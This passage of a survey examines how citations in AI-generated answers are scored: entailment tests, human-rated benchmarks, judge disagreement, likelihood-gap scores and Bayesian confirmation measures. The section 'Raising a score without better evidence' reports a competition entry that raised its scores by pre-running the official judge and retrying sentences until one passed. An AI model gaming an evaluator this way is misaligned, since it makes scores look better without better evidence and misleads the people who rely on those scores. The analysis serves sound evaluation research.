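*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that entailment is the wrong test even when a classifier applies it correctly, mainly because it considers only the passages the model cited. If a model explains inertia and cites a science fiction film script that defines it properly, the citation gets full marks because the script entails the explanation, even if the search also returned a physics textbook. A passage that supports only part of a sentence gets no credit for precision, even if the search found nothing better and the passage would help a reader check the sentence.

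They also object to penalising sentences that don't need a citation, such as those that repeat the user's question, state a conclusion that follows from earlier sentences, or only connect parts of the answer.

A team mostly from Amazon's AI labs built a benchmark called CiteBench to find out what people value in citations. Four language models each answered 300 questions using ten retrieved passages per question, which gave 1,200 answers. Three annotators independently reviewed every answer and could see all ten passages. They decided whether each sentence should cite one of the passages, listed changes that would improve the citations, and rated each sentence's citations from 1 to 5. The final rating was the average of their three ratings. Their ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.774, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

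About 13 percent of sentences did not need a citation, and 62 percent of the ratings were 5. When annotators wanted changes, the reason was often something other than missing support. They asked for a more credible source in 6.7 percent of their decisions about citations, deleted misleading citations in 6.9 percent, and removed redundant ones in 4.5 percent.

Xu and colleagues then measured how well several automatic scores correlated with the ratings:

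| Score | Model | Per sentence | Per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-AIS recall | entailment classifier | 0.409 | 0.223 |
| AttrScore (strict version) | GPT-4o | 0.449 | 0.221 |
| LQAC recall | GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval-Auto | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.668 |

Auto-AIS recall applies the entailment test from the previous section to all of a sentence's citations together. AttrScore evaluates each citation separately. LQAC, a metric for answers about long documents, gives the maximum score to sentences that need no citation.

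To imitate the annotators, CiteEval-Auto has GPT-4o leave out sentences that need no citation, then list changes to the citations and rate them from 1 to 5. The final score combines this rating with one calculated from the types of change, using weights fitted to human ratings of 200 answers. The correlations come from the other 1,000 answers.

CiteEval-Auto correlates better with the annotators' ratings partly because it follows the same guidelines they did. The result shows that Auto-AIS recall is a poor substitute for these readers' overall opinion of a citation, but not that CiteEval-Auto is better at deciding whether a passage establishes a claim.

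### What the scores find in working systems

Onweller and colleagues, who ran the 14-model test described in the first section, work at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Factual support among the large developers' models ranged from 39 percent (GPT-5 Mini) to 77 percent (Claude Opus 4.5). The three open-weight models scored between 24 and 51 percent and produced a usable report with citations for only 17 to 40 percent of queries.

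The team also varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, a model could make before writing its report. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed the factual check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

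More than 92 percent of the links worked and led to relevant pages at every depth, so the extra searching did not lead the models to worse pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models confuse facts from different pages when there are too many to combine.

Their way of pairing claims with citations may also contribute to the fall. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, their software applies it to every uncited sentence before it, though it may belong only to the last one. The software also checks each citation separately, so a claim that needs two pages to support it, like the comparison of Lake Arn and Lake Bell, fails both checks. Reports based on more pages probably contain more claims of this kind. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the percentages may not describe current systems.

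Medical citations show a similar gap between links that work and sources that support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had three open-weight models research unsolved biomedical questions and checked the 4,863 papers and trial records they cited. Only 0.7 percent did not exist, but a judge that read titles and abstracts found that 15.9 percent of the rest did not support the claim. One model wrote, roughly correctly, that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91 percent effective, but it cited an eye study that never mentioned a vaccine.

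Jeong, who works at the AI company Upstage, used GLM-5.1 as the main judge, although it was also one of the models under test. Repeating the check with Claude Opus 4.7 gave a lower rate, 10.6 percent. The two judges had a kappa of 0.755 on a sample of 118 citations. In a small check, people without medical training flagged fewer citations than the models did, with kappas of only 0.29 and 0.51. Medical experts have not yet reviewed the labels.

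The rate also depends heavily on how an evaluator treats partial support. Jeong puts the share of partly supported citations at 28 percent in one place and 47 percent in another. Counting these as failures would raise the failure rate from 15.9 percent to 44 or 63 percent.

### Why different judges report different rates

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic judges on the same cited answers to measure how much the reported share of unsupported citations depends on the judge. The share ranged from about 3 percent with the most lenient judge to as much as 18 percent with the strictest.

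On 208 human-labelled claims about scientific papers, three of these judges ranked supported claims above unsupported ones about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.90, but their cut-offs differed widely. At their normal settings, the most lenient judge accepted 90 percent of the supported claims, GPT-4o 46 percent and the strictest 25 percent. Much of the 18 percent therefore probably consists of good citations that the strict judge wrongly rejected.

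The judges also flagged different citations. Goo and colleagues compared three judges on 300 real citations and found that 60 to 80 percent of the citations flagged by one judge were acceptable to another. A hypothetical example with similar numbers shows how judges can differ this much and still agree on most citations. Suppose two judges each flag 30 of 300 citations, with 9 in common. They agree on 258 citations, or 86 percent, but each accepts 21 of the 30 that the other flagged, or 70 percent.

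One proposal is to use human labels to set the cut-off score for flagging a citation as unsupported. Suppose an evaluator has 99 citations that people have labelled unsupported, and wants to catch 90 percent of new ones. The evaluator sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible places in the order, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being flagged.

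The method's accuracy depends on the examples used to set its cut-off. Goo and colleagues first used easy cases, in which the passage came from the right paper but had nothing to do with the claim. The resulting rule caught 90 percent of other cases like these, but only 37 percent of realistic ones, in which the passage was on the right topic but did not support the claim. They also warn against shortening the cited passage to save time, because this makes the unsupported rate look several times higher.

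### Raising a score without better evidence

If developers know how a score works, they can raise it without improving the evidence. In one task of the *CheckThat! 2026* competition, software had to write a fact-checking article about a claim, using a set of web pages. The overall score averaged four measures. The first was an entailment score that compared the article with a professional fact-checker's article. Citation precision and recall were calculated using Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, and the fourth measure was the share of the web pages that the article cited.

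For the entailment score, software cut both articles into chunks of three sentences and used a classifier trained on MNLI to find each chunk's best match in the other article. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes how the team that came second out of 11 designed its entry around the scoring. The team found that chunks written in the style of the professional articles score higher "regardless of factual content alignment".

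Their software filled in a template with a sentence copied from each page and wrote no prose of its own. In tests on earlier articles, adding "According to" and the website's name before each copied sentence raised the entailment score by 0.010 and citation precision and recall by 0.035. This told readers where a statement came from but gave them no better evidence for it, because the copied sentences were unchanged. Articles written in full by language models scored lower than those made with the template.

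The gain in entailment was small, and Galat and Rizoiu did not test false statements written in the right style, so it is unknown how high a false article could score on style alone. This score also compares the article with another article, so it does not directly test whether the cited pages support the text.

The team raised the citation scores more directly by having its software run the competition's own judge, with the same prompt, on each sentence before copying it. If a sentence failed, the software tried the next one on the page. This raised precision and recall by 0.031 in the same tests and left entailment almost unchanged.

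Repeated attempts of this kind can exploit a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 10 percent of unsupported sentences, and its mistakes are independent, a system that tries five unsupported sentences has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

The winning team had citation precision and recall of 0.671, compared with 0.299 for Galat and Rizoiu, but cited only 56 percent of the pages. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that the winners left out citations the judge would have rejected. Leaving them out could improve an article if the judge is right, but it also means a high score may come from citing less.

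### Weak scorers and mixed labels

BERTScore and MiniCheck predicted the human labels on LFQA well, so the MNLI classifier's failure on the same labels is a weakness of the classifier. The small judge in the fact-checking competition also seems to have been weak. Before any improvements, the team's template had precision and recall of only 0.335 on the competition's test articles, even though its cited sentences were copied straight from the pages and should pass any reasonable entailment test.

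All eight automatic scorers did poorly on ExpertQA, and flaws in the scorers and in the human labels may both be reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.731, so the human labels contain a pattern that the cheaper scorers miss. But Ding and colleagues call the dataset underspecified, and when two models gave yes-or-no labels to 40 of its pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human label only 58 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 63 percent.

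Some annotators label a claim by how probable they find it rather than by whether the cited passage supports it. This may have happened with the sentence about Swift and Styles, if the judge already believed it and did not look for it in the passage. An annotator would make the same mistake by accepting an article about who invented aspirin as support for the claim that aspirin can irritate the stomach. An entailment classifier that correctly rejects such a citation scores lower because it disagrees with the human label.

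The label "partial support" can also be ambiguous. TREC's instructions define it as support for some of the information in a sentence, and reserve "no support" for passages that are completely irrelevant. The drug trial from the previous section fits neither definition, because it makes the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure much more probable without establishing any part of it. An annotator who counts evidence that makes a claim more probable might choose "partial support", while one who looks for a statement of the claim would choose "no support". Thakur and colleagues found that people and GPT-4o disagreed mainly over partial support, and this ambiguity may be one reason.

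CiteBench's ratings deliberately include source quality. A reader who trusts a textbook more than a film script should be more confident in a claim after finding it in the textbook, so credibility affects the posterior. Redundancy affects incremental support, because a second page that repeats the first adds little for someone who has read both. An entailment score doesn't capture these differences, so even a perfect entailment classifier would disagree with some of the ratings.

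The annotators agreed with each other fairly well, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain most of the low correlation for Auto-AIS recall. Using a stronger model did not help much, since AttrScore with GPT-4o reached only 0.449. Scores that accounted for whether a sentence needed a citation did much better, which suggests that much of the gap comes from measuring something different from what the annotators rated. An evaluator could test this by having annotators record separately whether the passage establishes the claim and whether they trust its source.

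## Scores based on how likely the text is with and without the source

Another family of scores compares how likely a language model is to write the same answer with and without the source. These scores need no labels, whereas entailment classifiers depend on the people who labeled their training examples and on how well those examples match new answers.

### The procedure

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It can also score a text it didn't write. The evaluator places the text after a prompt, reads the probability of each token given everything before it, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole text.

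To score a cited answer, the evaluator keeps the wording fixed and does this twice, first with the question and the source in the prompt and then with the question alone. The gap is the difference between the two log-probabilities, divided by the number of tokens, n:

gap = [log P(answer | question, source) − log P(answer | question)] / n

Suppose the answer is "It closes on Mondays", the source is the guidebook from earlier sections, and each word is one token. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

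| | It | closes | on | Mondays | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the guidebook | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.162 |
| Without it | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.0135 |
| Ratio | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 12 |

The guidebook makes the answer 12 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 12 is 2.48, and dividing by four tokens gives a gap of 0.62.

Apart from the division by n, this is log R, the logarithm of the ratio measure. The answer is the claim h, the source is the evidence e, and the question is part of the background. Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023) state this connection explicitly in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*. Their score for chatbot replies, PMI-Faith, is the pointwise mutual information of the reply and the document, with the conversation so far in both prompts. On 11,059 replies labelled by people, it had an AUROC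 of 0.907, compared with 0.804 for the best of the older scores, a simple measure of shared words. When they left the conversation out of both prompts, PMI-Faith fell to 0.861, because many replies make sense only as a response to what came before.

Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, start from perplexity, which for a single word is 1 divided by its probability. They ignore function words and words from the question, average the perplexities of the remaining words, and divide the average without the source by the average with it. If x is the result, the score is

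ConSens = (x − 1) / (x + 1)

This has the same form and range (−1 to 1) as Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure. Their measure applies the formula to the likelihood ratio (LR), whereas this one applies it to x, which is related to R. The two differ because x averages the perplexities themselves rather than their logarithms, which lets the least expected words dominate.

In an example from Vankov and colleagues, the answer is that David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist. Without a source, "biochemist" has a perplexity of about 4,800. A passage about Baker's methods for designing proteins lowers this to 264, and the whole answer gets a ConSens score of 0.91. A passage describing David Baker as an English footballer raises the perplexity to about 234,000, and the answer scores −0.94. A strict entailment classifier might reject the protein passage because it never uses the word "biochemist",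 but ConSens scores it highly because it makes the answer more likely.

Vankov and colleagues also removed the two most important sentences from each of 657 biomedical abstracts. ConSens ranked full abstracts above shortened ones with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.75 for a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo. This is good evidence that the score responds to the relevant sentences, but weaker evidence about whether people would accept the citations, since the labels recorded only which version of the abstract was in the prompt.

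Companies with closed models often don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate these scores. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) used open models for this reason in *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They applied the same formula to the question instead of the answer, and found that models tended to answer more accurately when the retrieved documents made the question more likely. When one model scores another's answer, the difference in likelihood shows how the source affects the scoring model, but the source may have affected the model that wrote the answer differently.

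### Likely to be written and likely to be true

These scores use the probability that a model writes a particular string of words in place of the probability that a claim is true. The two differ partly because a claim can be worded in many ways, and those wordings share the available probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what to use to submerge oneself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't on the list, and this leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath". Similarly, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

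Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase such as "the answer is". This raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33 to 58 percent on one set of science questions, but lowered it from 74 to 63 percent on another.

A short calculation shows when the division works. The probability of a wording is the probability that the model makes the claim at all, multiplied by the share of that probability that goes to this wording. If the source leaves the shares unchanged, they cancel:

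P(wording | e) / P(wording) = P(claim | e) / P(claim)

R for the string then equals R for the claim, where "the claim" means the event that the model makes the claim. The wording's share does not cancel in the difference measure D, so for a wording with a 5 percent share, D for the string is only a twentieth of D for the claim. This is a good reason to use a ratio for text, whatever its faults as a measure of support.

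But sources do change the shares, because models tend to repeat words they have just read. Suppose the guidebook raises the probability of the claim about Mondays from 0.5 to 0.9, so R is 1.8. It also raises the share of the wording "closes on Mondays" from 40 to 80 percent and lowers the share of "is shut every Monday" from 5 to 1 percent. R is then 3.6 for the first wording and 0.36 for the second, so the guidebook appears to count against an accurate paraphrase of its own entry.

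Nandwani and colleagues found that PMI-Faith encouraged copying when they used it to help choose each word of a reply. It sometimes selected words from the document that didn't fit the grammar, so they allowed only words that were already fairly likely. *TrustMargin* (2026) deals with a related effect by adding a third prompt, which contains the passages but not the question, to estimate how much the passages favour a phrase regardless of what the user asked.

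The probability that a model makes a claim, even counting every wording, differs from the probability that the claim is true. Holtzman and colleagues point out that language models learn what people are likely to write. Almost every museum has a roof, but few people mention it. Given a page about a roof leak, a model would be much more likely to write "the museum has a roof", although readers would have believed that without the page.

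### Faults that carry over from the ratio measure

R gives a cautious claim and an overstated one the same score, as it did with jacks and face cards. If a page says that a festival takes place in the summer, a scorer whose word probabilities matched a reader's beliefs would give "in the summer" and "in July" the same score, though the page establishes only the first. Copying may help here, since a scorer tends to give a higher probability to words that appear in the source, which would favor "in the summer".

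R is symmetric in the source and the answer, so you can't tell from a high total whether the answer goes beyond the source or the source goes beyond the answer. With language models the symmetry holds only roughly, because they process a source followed by an answer and an answer followed by a source as different texts.

Because the gap is divided by n, irrelevant details can lower it even when R stays the same. If the answer becomes "It closes on Mondays and its director is left-handed", and the guidebook has no effect on the five extra words, R is still 12, but there are now nine tokens, so the gap falls from 0.62 to 0.28. This penalises padding, but crudely, because five harmless words of introduction would lower the gap by the same amount. In a long sentence, one invented detail may hardly change the average. As with the other measures, splitting the sentence before scoring it works better.

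### A test on individual sentences

PMI-Faith and ConSens score whole replies and answers. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) tests whether the gap can be used to find a single unsupported sentence in a longer answer. It uses three benchmarks: RAGTruth (summaries, text written from data, and answers to questions), TofuEval (meeting summaries), and RAGBench (short answers to factual questions). Six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored sentences from RAGTruth, and the largest also scored the other two benchmarks. None of the six had written the answers they scored.

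On RAGTruth, the gap had an AUROC between 0.717 and 0.745, depending on the scorer. Perplexity with the source in the prompt, which measures only how unexpected a sentence is, scored between 0.597 and 0.666. Most of the gap's performance therefore comes from comparing the prompts with and without the source. The gap's results are well below the 0.907 that Nandwani and colleagues reported. The unsupported replies they tested included generic ones that could suit almost any document, which should be easy to detect with this kind of score.

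Scoring each sentence separately worked better than giving every sentence the gap of its whole answer. The AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.745 on RAGTruth, from 0.668 to 0.700 on TofuEval and from 0.535 to 0.603 on RAGBench. On RAGTruth, the lowest sentence gap in an answer also identified answers with at least one unsupported sentence, with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.736 for the average gap, in which well-supported sentences can offset an unsupported one.

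Bouke ran several other checkers on the same sentences. The table gives AUROCs, with the 14-billion-parameter model as the scorer for the gap.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap and other features, combined by a trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore (trained checker) | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
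| MiniCheck (trained checker) | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judge is the most accurate on every benchmark. The gap's main advantage over the judge is that it takes less computation. The smallest scorer needs about one forty-seventh as much and still reaches 0.717 on RAGTruth. MiniCheck needs only about 1.7 times as much computation as the smallest scorer and is far more accurate. An evaluator who can use MiniCheck has little reason to use the gap alone, unless the texts are very unlike MiniCheck's training data.

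Adding the gap and related features to other checkers helped only the weaker ones. It raised the entailment classifier's AUROC on RAGTruth from 0.721 to 0.793 but did not improve the judge or the best version of MiniCheck. Bouke recommends using the gap to choose which sentences a person should review first, but not to delete sentences automatically. An unsupported sentence on the same topic as the source can still become more likely when the source is in the prompt, so the gap can miss it.

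The gap is weakest on RAGBench. Bouke attributes this to the scorer's training, which often lets it produce a short factual answer without the source, so adding the source makes little difference even when it supports the answer. This is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate the cause. MiniCheck and AlignScore, which don't compare the answer with and without the source, also did badly on RAGBench, and almost a quarter of the cases exceeded the scorer's length limit. The question-and-answer format is not the problem, because the combined classifier had its highest AUROC on RAGTruth, 0.800, on answers to questions.

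### Old evidence in a new form

The difficulty Bouke describes is closely related to the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). Christensen also discusses a less famous problem about hypotheses that are already probable. Once a person is almost certain of a hypothesis, no evidence can raise its probability much, so the person seems to have no significant evidence for their most confident beliefs.

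Both problems arise when a scorer's training data include the cited page. The scorer's parameters still encode what it learned from the page after the page is removed from the prompt, so P(answer | question), which is meant to be a prior, already reflects the source.

Suppose a scorer gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.98 as the capital of Germany without a source. The largest possible value of log R is then log(1/0.98), or about 0.02. If the scorer gives the correct name of a small town's mayor a probability of 0.001, the limit is about 6.9. A page that states the answer could score 0.01 for Berlin and 6 for the mayor. An irrelevant page would score about 0 for both, so a good citation for Berlin gets almost the same score as a useless one.

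### Replies to the problem, as scoring procedures

Ellery Eells and John Earman suggested that e is evidence for h if learning e once raised the probability of h. To apply this to a model, one would compare the answer's probability under copies saved just before and just after training on the page. Christensen objects that the result depends on the order of discovery. Someone who finds deer droppings in a wood becomes almost certain that deer live there, so an antler found an hour later adds almost nothing, though it is equally good evidence. Likewise, a Berlin page would barely raise the answer's probability if the model happened to train on it after a thousand others.

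A more popular reply, which Colin Howson defended in 1984, uses a counterfactual prior, the probability that h would have had if the person had not known e. For language models, an evaluator could approximate this prior by training a scorer without the page, or by using a scorer that finished training before the page existed. Christensen reports the objection that "what the person would have believed" may not determine a single set of probabilities. The evaluator has the same problem when deciding what to remove from the training data. If only the page is removed and its copies remain, the scorer would still answer "Berlin", but removing every text that implies the answer would also remove much of German history.

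An approximation that takes less compute is to choose a scorer that relies less on what it learned in training. Vankov and colleagues used a model with only 1 billion parameters, citing evidence that small models are more likely to follow the text in the prompt. When they looked for the most influential of three retrieved documents, the AUROC was 0.88 with this scorer and 0.82 with one of 70 billion parameters. In their other two experiments, the large model did about as well as the small one. On RAGTruth, Bouke's best scorer was the largest, perhaps because larger models also read better. Bouke did not try a small scorer on RAGBench, where a scorer that remembers less from training should help most.

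Daniel Garber proposed another solution, in which a scientist who has long known e learns that h implies e. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that approaches of this kind can't solve the problem.

Christensen responds with the measure S, which is the probability of the claim if the evidence is true minus its probability if the evidence is false. Suppose a die is rolled out of sight, the claim is that the number is odd, and the evidence is that it is low (1 to 3). The probability of an odd number is 2/3 if the number is low and 1/3 if it is high, so S is 1/3. If an observer then becomes 99 percent sure that the number is low, the difference measure D drops from 0.17 to 0.003 and LR drops from 2 to about 1.015, but S is still 1/3. James Joyce, who also defends S, thinks S and D measure two different, equally legitimate kinds of evidential relevance.

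To calculate S, an evaluator would replace the empty prompt with one in which the source's information is false. For example, the evaluator could change the page so that it names Bonn as the capital. If the probability of "Berlin" is 0.99 with the original page and 0.20 with the changed page, S is 0.79. The difference between the original page and an empty prompt would be only 0.01.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar contrast to test models directly. It pairs each question with two passages, one that contains the answer and a minimally altered version that does not. A model passes if it answers from the first and declines to answer from the second. A correct answer from the altered passage suggests that the model is relying on its training. However, the altered passage lacks the information, whereas S requires a passage in which the information is false.

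That passage is hard to create because a page can be wrong in countless ways, whereas a claim has only one negation. P(h|¬e) averages over all of those ways, and most of them damage the claim much less than a page that names Bonn does. A score based on the Bonn page compares two particular sources, so its size depends on which alternative the evaluator chose.

Eells and Fitelson (2000), in *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence*, criticised S because it can give different scores to two pieces of evidence that leave the same claim equally probable. Climenhaga (2012), in *A problem for the alternative difference measure of confirmation*, notes that their only argument was that popular Bayesian solutions to other puzzles rule out such differences, and gives a more direct one. A detective suspects that a murderer escaped through a forest, and then finds the weapon there. The probability of the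 escape route is 0.9986 and LR is 700 whether the detective reports "the weapon is in the forest" or "the weapon is in sector 12 of the forest". But S is 0.77 for the first report and 0.50 for the second, because if the second were false, the weapon could still be elsewhere in the forest.

A scoring procedure based on S could therefore give a source a lower score because it is precise. If the evaluator changed "sector 12" to "sector 40", the altered report would support the escape route just as well as the original, and the score would be about 0. To avoid this, the evaluator has to know which part of the passage supports the claim before measuring the support.

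S also fails when a claim has several good sources. Christensen shows that after someone finds both the droppings and the antler, neither gives much S-support to the claim about deer, because the other would be enough without it. Likewise, a scorer's training data includes a vast number of texts saying "Berlin is the capital of Germany", so one page being false should hardly change the probability it assigns to that claim. If the Bonn page does lower the probability of "Berlin", the main reason may be that the scorer follows its prompt even when the prompt contradicts what it learned in training.

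Christensen concludes that no measure based only on a person's present degrees of belief can work in every case, because people distinguish between specific evidence and background assumptions. An evaluator who scores citations has to make the same distinction. A reader who already knows the capital of Germany learns little from the page, so a gap near 0 is correct for that reader. Someone checking whether the page supports the sentence needs a score computed as if the capital were unknown, and neither an empty prompt nor an altered page guarantees this.

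### Comparing a true condition with a false one

A recent score uses the likelihood ratio instead of R. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, also keep the wording of a claim fixed and score it under two prompts, but neither prompt contains a source. One describes the text that follows as a factual statement and the other as a non-factual one. The score is

log P(claim | factual) − log P(claim | non-factual)

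This score is a weight of evidence (log LR) in which the wording of the claim is the evidence and its truth is the hypothesis. Adding the log prior odds gives the log posterior odds. If a model is three times as likely to write a sentence under the factual prompt, and half of such sentences are true, the probability that this one is true is 0.75. If only a tenth are true, it is 0.25. Srey and colleagues divide by the number of tokens and average over five versions of the prompts, so their posterior is an approximation.

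As with the gap, comparing two prompts cancels much of the effect of rare wording, which lowers both probabilities. On 48,680 short statements in eight languages, the two log-probabilities had average AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.60 separately, while their difference had 0.69. The difference did no better on average than asking the model whether the statement is true. Its AUROC was highest in English, at 0.78, and only 0.58 in Hindi.

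The posterior is also sensitive to the prior. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the posterior differed from the actual share of true statements by about 0.1 on average. When as much as 90 percent of the statements were of one kind but the prior stayed at 50 percent, this error rose to as much as 0.4. Using the correct prior reduced it to as little as 0.04.

This score measures how probable a claim is given the model's training, so it can't show whether a particular page supports the claim. "Aspirin can irritate the stomach" would get the same score whether the citation was to a pharmacology textbook or to an article about who invented aspirin.

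To get a likelihood ratio that does concern the source, an evaluator could keep the page fixed and change the claim. The scorer would estimate the probability of the page's text after "the museum closes on Mondays" and again after "the museum does not close on Mondays". Old evidence would be a problem here too, because a scorer that had memorised the page might give its text about the same probability after either sentence, making the ratio close to 1. Christensen shows that the same limit applies to people. If someone is 99 percent sure of the evidence and 75 percent sure of the hypothesis, the ratio can't be higher than about 1.04.

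## Asking a model how probable a claim is

The scores in the previous section measure how likely a model is to write certain words. To calculate D, R, LR or Z for the claim itself, an evaluator needs the claim's prior and posterior probabilities.

### Where the probabilities can come from

The simplest method is to ask a language model how probable the claim is, then ask again in a separate conversation with the source in the prompt. This works with closed models, and the answer covers every wording of the claim. But the numbers are coarse. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, had three models judge statements about everyday scenes, and between 25 and 42 percent of their answers were at most 5 percent or at least 95 percent. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, collected 13,056 probabilities from each of several models,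 and those that wrote their answers as text each used fewer than 100 different values.

A finer number is the probability that the model's next token is "yes" when it is asked whether the claim is true. This is still the probability of writing a word, but that word now affirms the whole claim. Like the scores in the previous section, this method needs access to token probabilities.

The third method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. A hundred answers give steps of one percentage point, which is too coarse for surprising claims. If the probability of a "yes" to the mayor's resignation is one in a thousand, there is a 90 percent chance that 100 answers will include no "yes". In that case, the estimated prior is 0 and R can't be calculated.

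Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, compared all three methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old. They gave the models pairs of passages that contained the same answer but differed in strength, for example a report from a reputable source and an anonymous post. Stated and sampled confidence were significantly higher with the stronger passage, but token probabilities were not.

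Panels of people can show what readers would believe, but they are slow and often disagree. Jhang reviews several attempts. Chen and colleagues collected probabilities for photo captions from crowd workers, whose answers had a correlation with one another of about 0.70. The ProbCOPA dataset has ratings from 25 to 30 people for each of 210 items, and these people used the middle of the scale much more than eight reasoning models did. BIRD used comparisons between pairs instead because it was so hard to get people to agree on probabilities.

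The wording of the scale matters too. The annotation instructions in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) use a scale from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported), which looks like Z, but they define 0 as both "neither supported nor refuted" and "equally likely to be true or false". The claim that aspirin can irritate the stomach, cited to an article about who invented aspirin, fits only the first description.

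### Whose prior to use

The prior could be the answering model's, a separate judge's, or a typical reader's. Suppose they all agree that the guidebook entry about the museum's closing day is nine times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Their priors still lead to different scores:

| Prior | Posterior | D | R | LR | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 9 | 0.44 |
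| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.088 | 1.10 | 9 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 1.01 | 9 | 0.89 |

If an evaluator compares two systems by D and uses each system's own prior, the system that knows more will get lower scores for the same citations. LR avoids this only if the systems agree on how likely the page is under each hypothesis.

The answering model's prior may also reflect the cited page already, which is the problem of old evidence again, and it includes the model's mistakes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models a set of arithmetic problems and identified each model's most common wrong answer to each problem. They then showed the model a wrong answer as if it came from a tool or a user. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own usual mistake 65 percent of the time, but comparable wrong answers only 6 percent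 of the time. If a source repeats a model's mistake, that model would therefore tend to give the mistaken claim a high posterior.

Using a separate judge makes comparisons fairer because every system is evaluated with the same prior, but the judge may share some of the answering model's errors. A typical reader's prior best fits the purpose of a citation because citations are meant for readers, but it is the hardest to obtain and varies between readers.

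An evaluator could avoid choosing between the measures by setting the prior to 0.5 for every claim, because D, R, LR and Z would then rank all citations in the same order as the posterior. But surprising claims would get posteriors that are much too high. With an LR of 20.4, the anonymous post would raise the probability of the mayor's resignation from 0.5 to 0.95, when the posterior should be 0.02. When Igoe and colleagues told models to assume a prior of 0.5 on a benchmark where half the hypotheses were true, the models' probabilities became somewhat more accurate overall but separated true hypotheses from false ones less well.

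### How models revise their probabilities

Even when the model's prior is sensible, D and the other measures are unreliable if the model revises that prior badly in response to evidence. Kim and colleagues tested three basic requirements: supporting evidence should raise confidence, conflicting evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. The table gives average stated confidence on science questions from the SciQ dataset.

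| Passage in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.925 |
| The passage that came with the question | 0.943 | 0.986 |
| Half of that passage | 0.928 | 0.948 |
| That passage plus sentences that contradict it | 0.945 | 0.977 |
| A passage altered to conflict with the answer | 0.827 | 0.875 |
| A passage from another question | 0.714 | 0.861 |

Supporting passages raised confidence, as they should. But irrelevant passages lowered it more than conflicting ones did, so an evaluator who computed D from these numbers would conclude that an irrelevant page is stronger evidence against a claim than a page that contradicts it. Passages from a different field, such as a maths solution for a science question, lowered confidence less.

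Each model rated its own answer, which could change with the passage, so these figures only approximate P(h) and P(h|e). GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 67 to 57 percent with conflicting passages, so it was sometimes rating a different claim. An evaluator of citations should ask about the same claim with and without the passage.

Jhang did keep it fixed. The main experiment used up to 240 pairs, each made up of a scene and a statement about it. For each pair, people had written one extra sentence to make the statement more likely and another to make it less likely. Models gave the prior and each posterior in separate conversations. The average shift in probability was in the right direction for all 15 model set-ups, ranging from 16 to 29 percentage points. Individual judgements were less reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol's moved the right way 83 percent of the time and the wrong way 9 percent. For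 OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, the figures were 55 and 16 percent.

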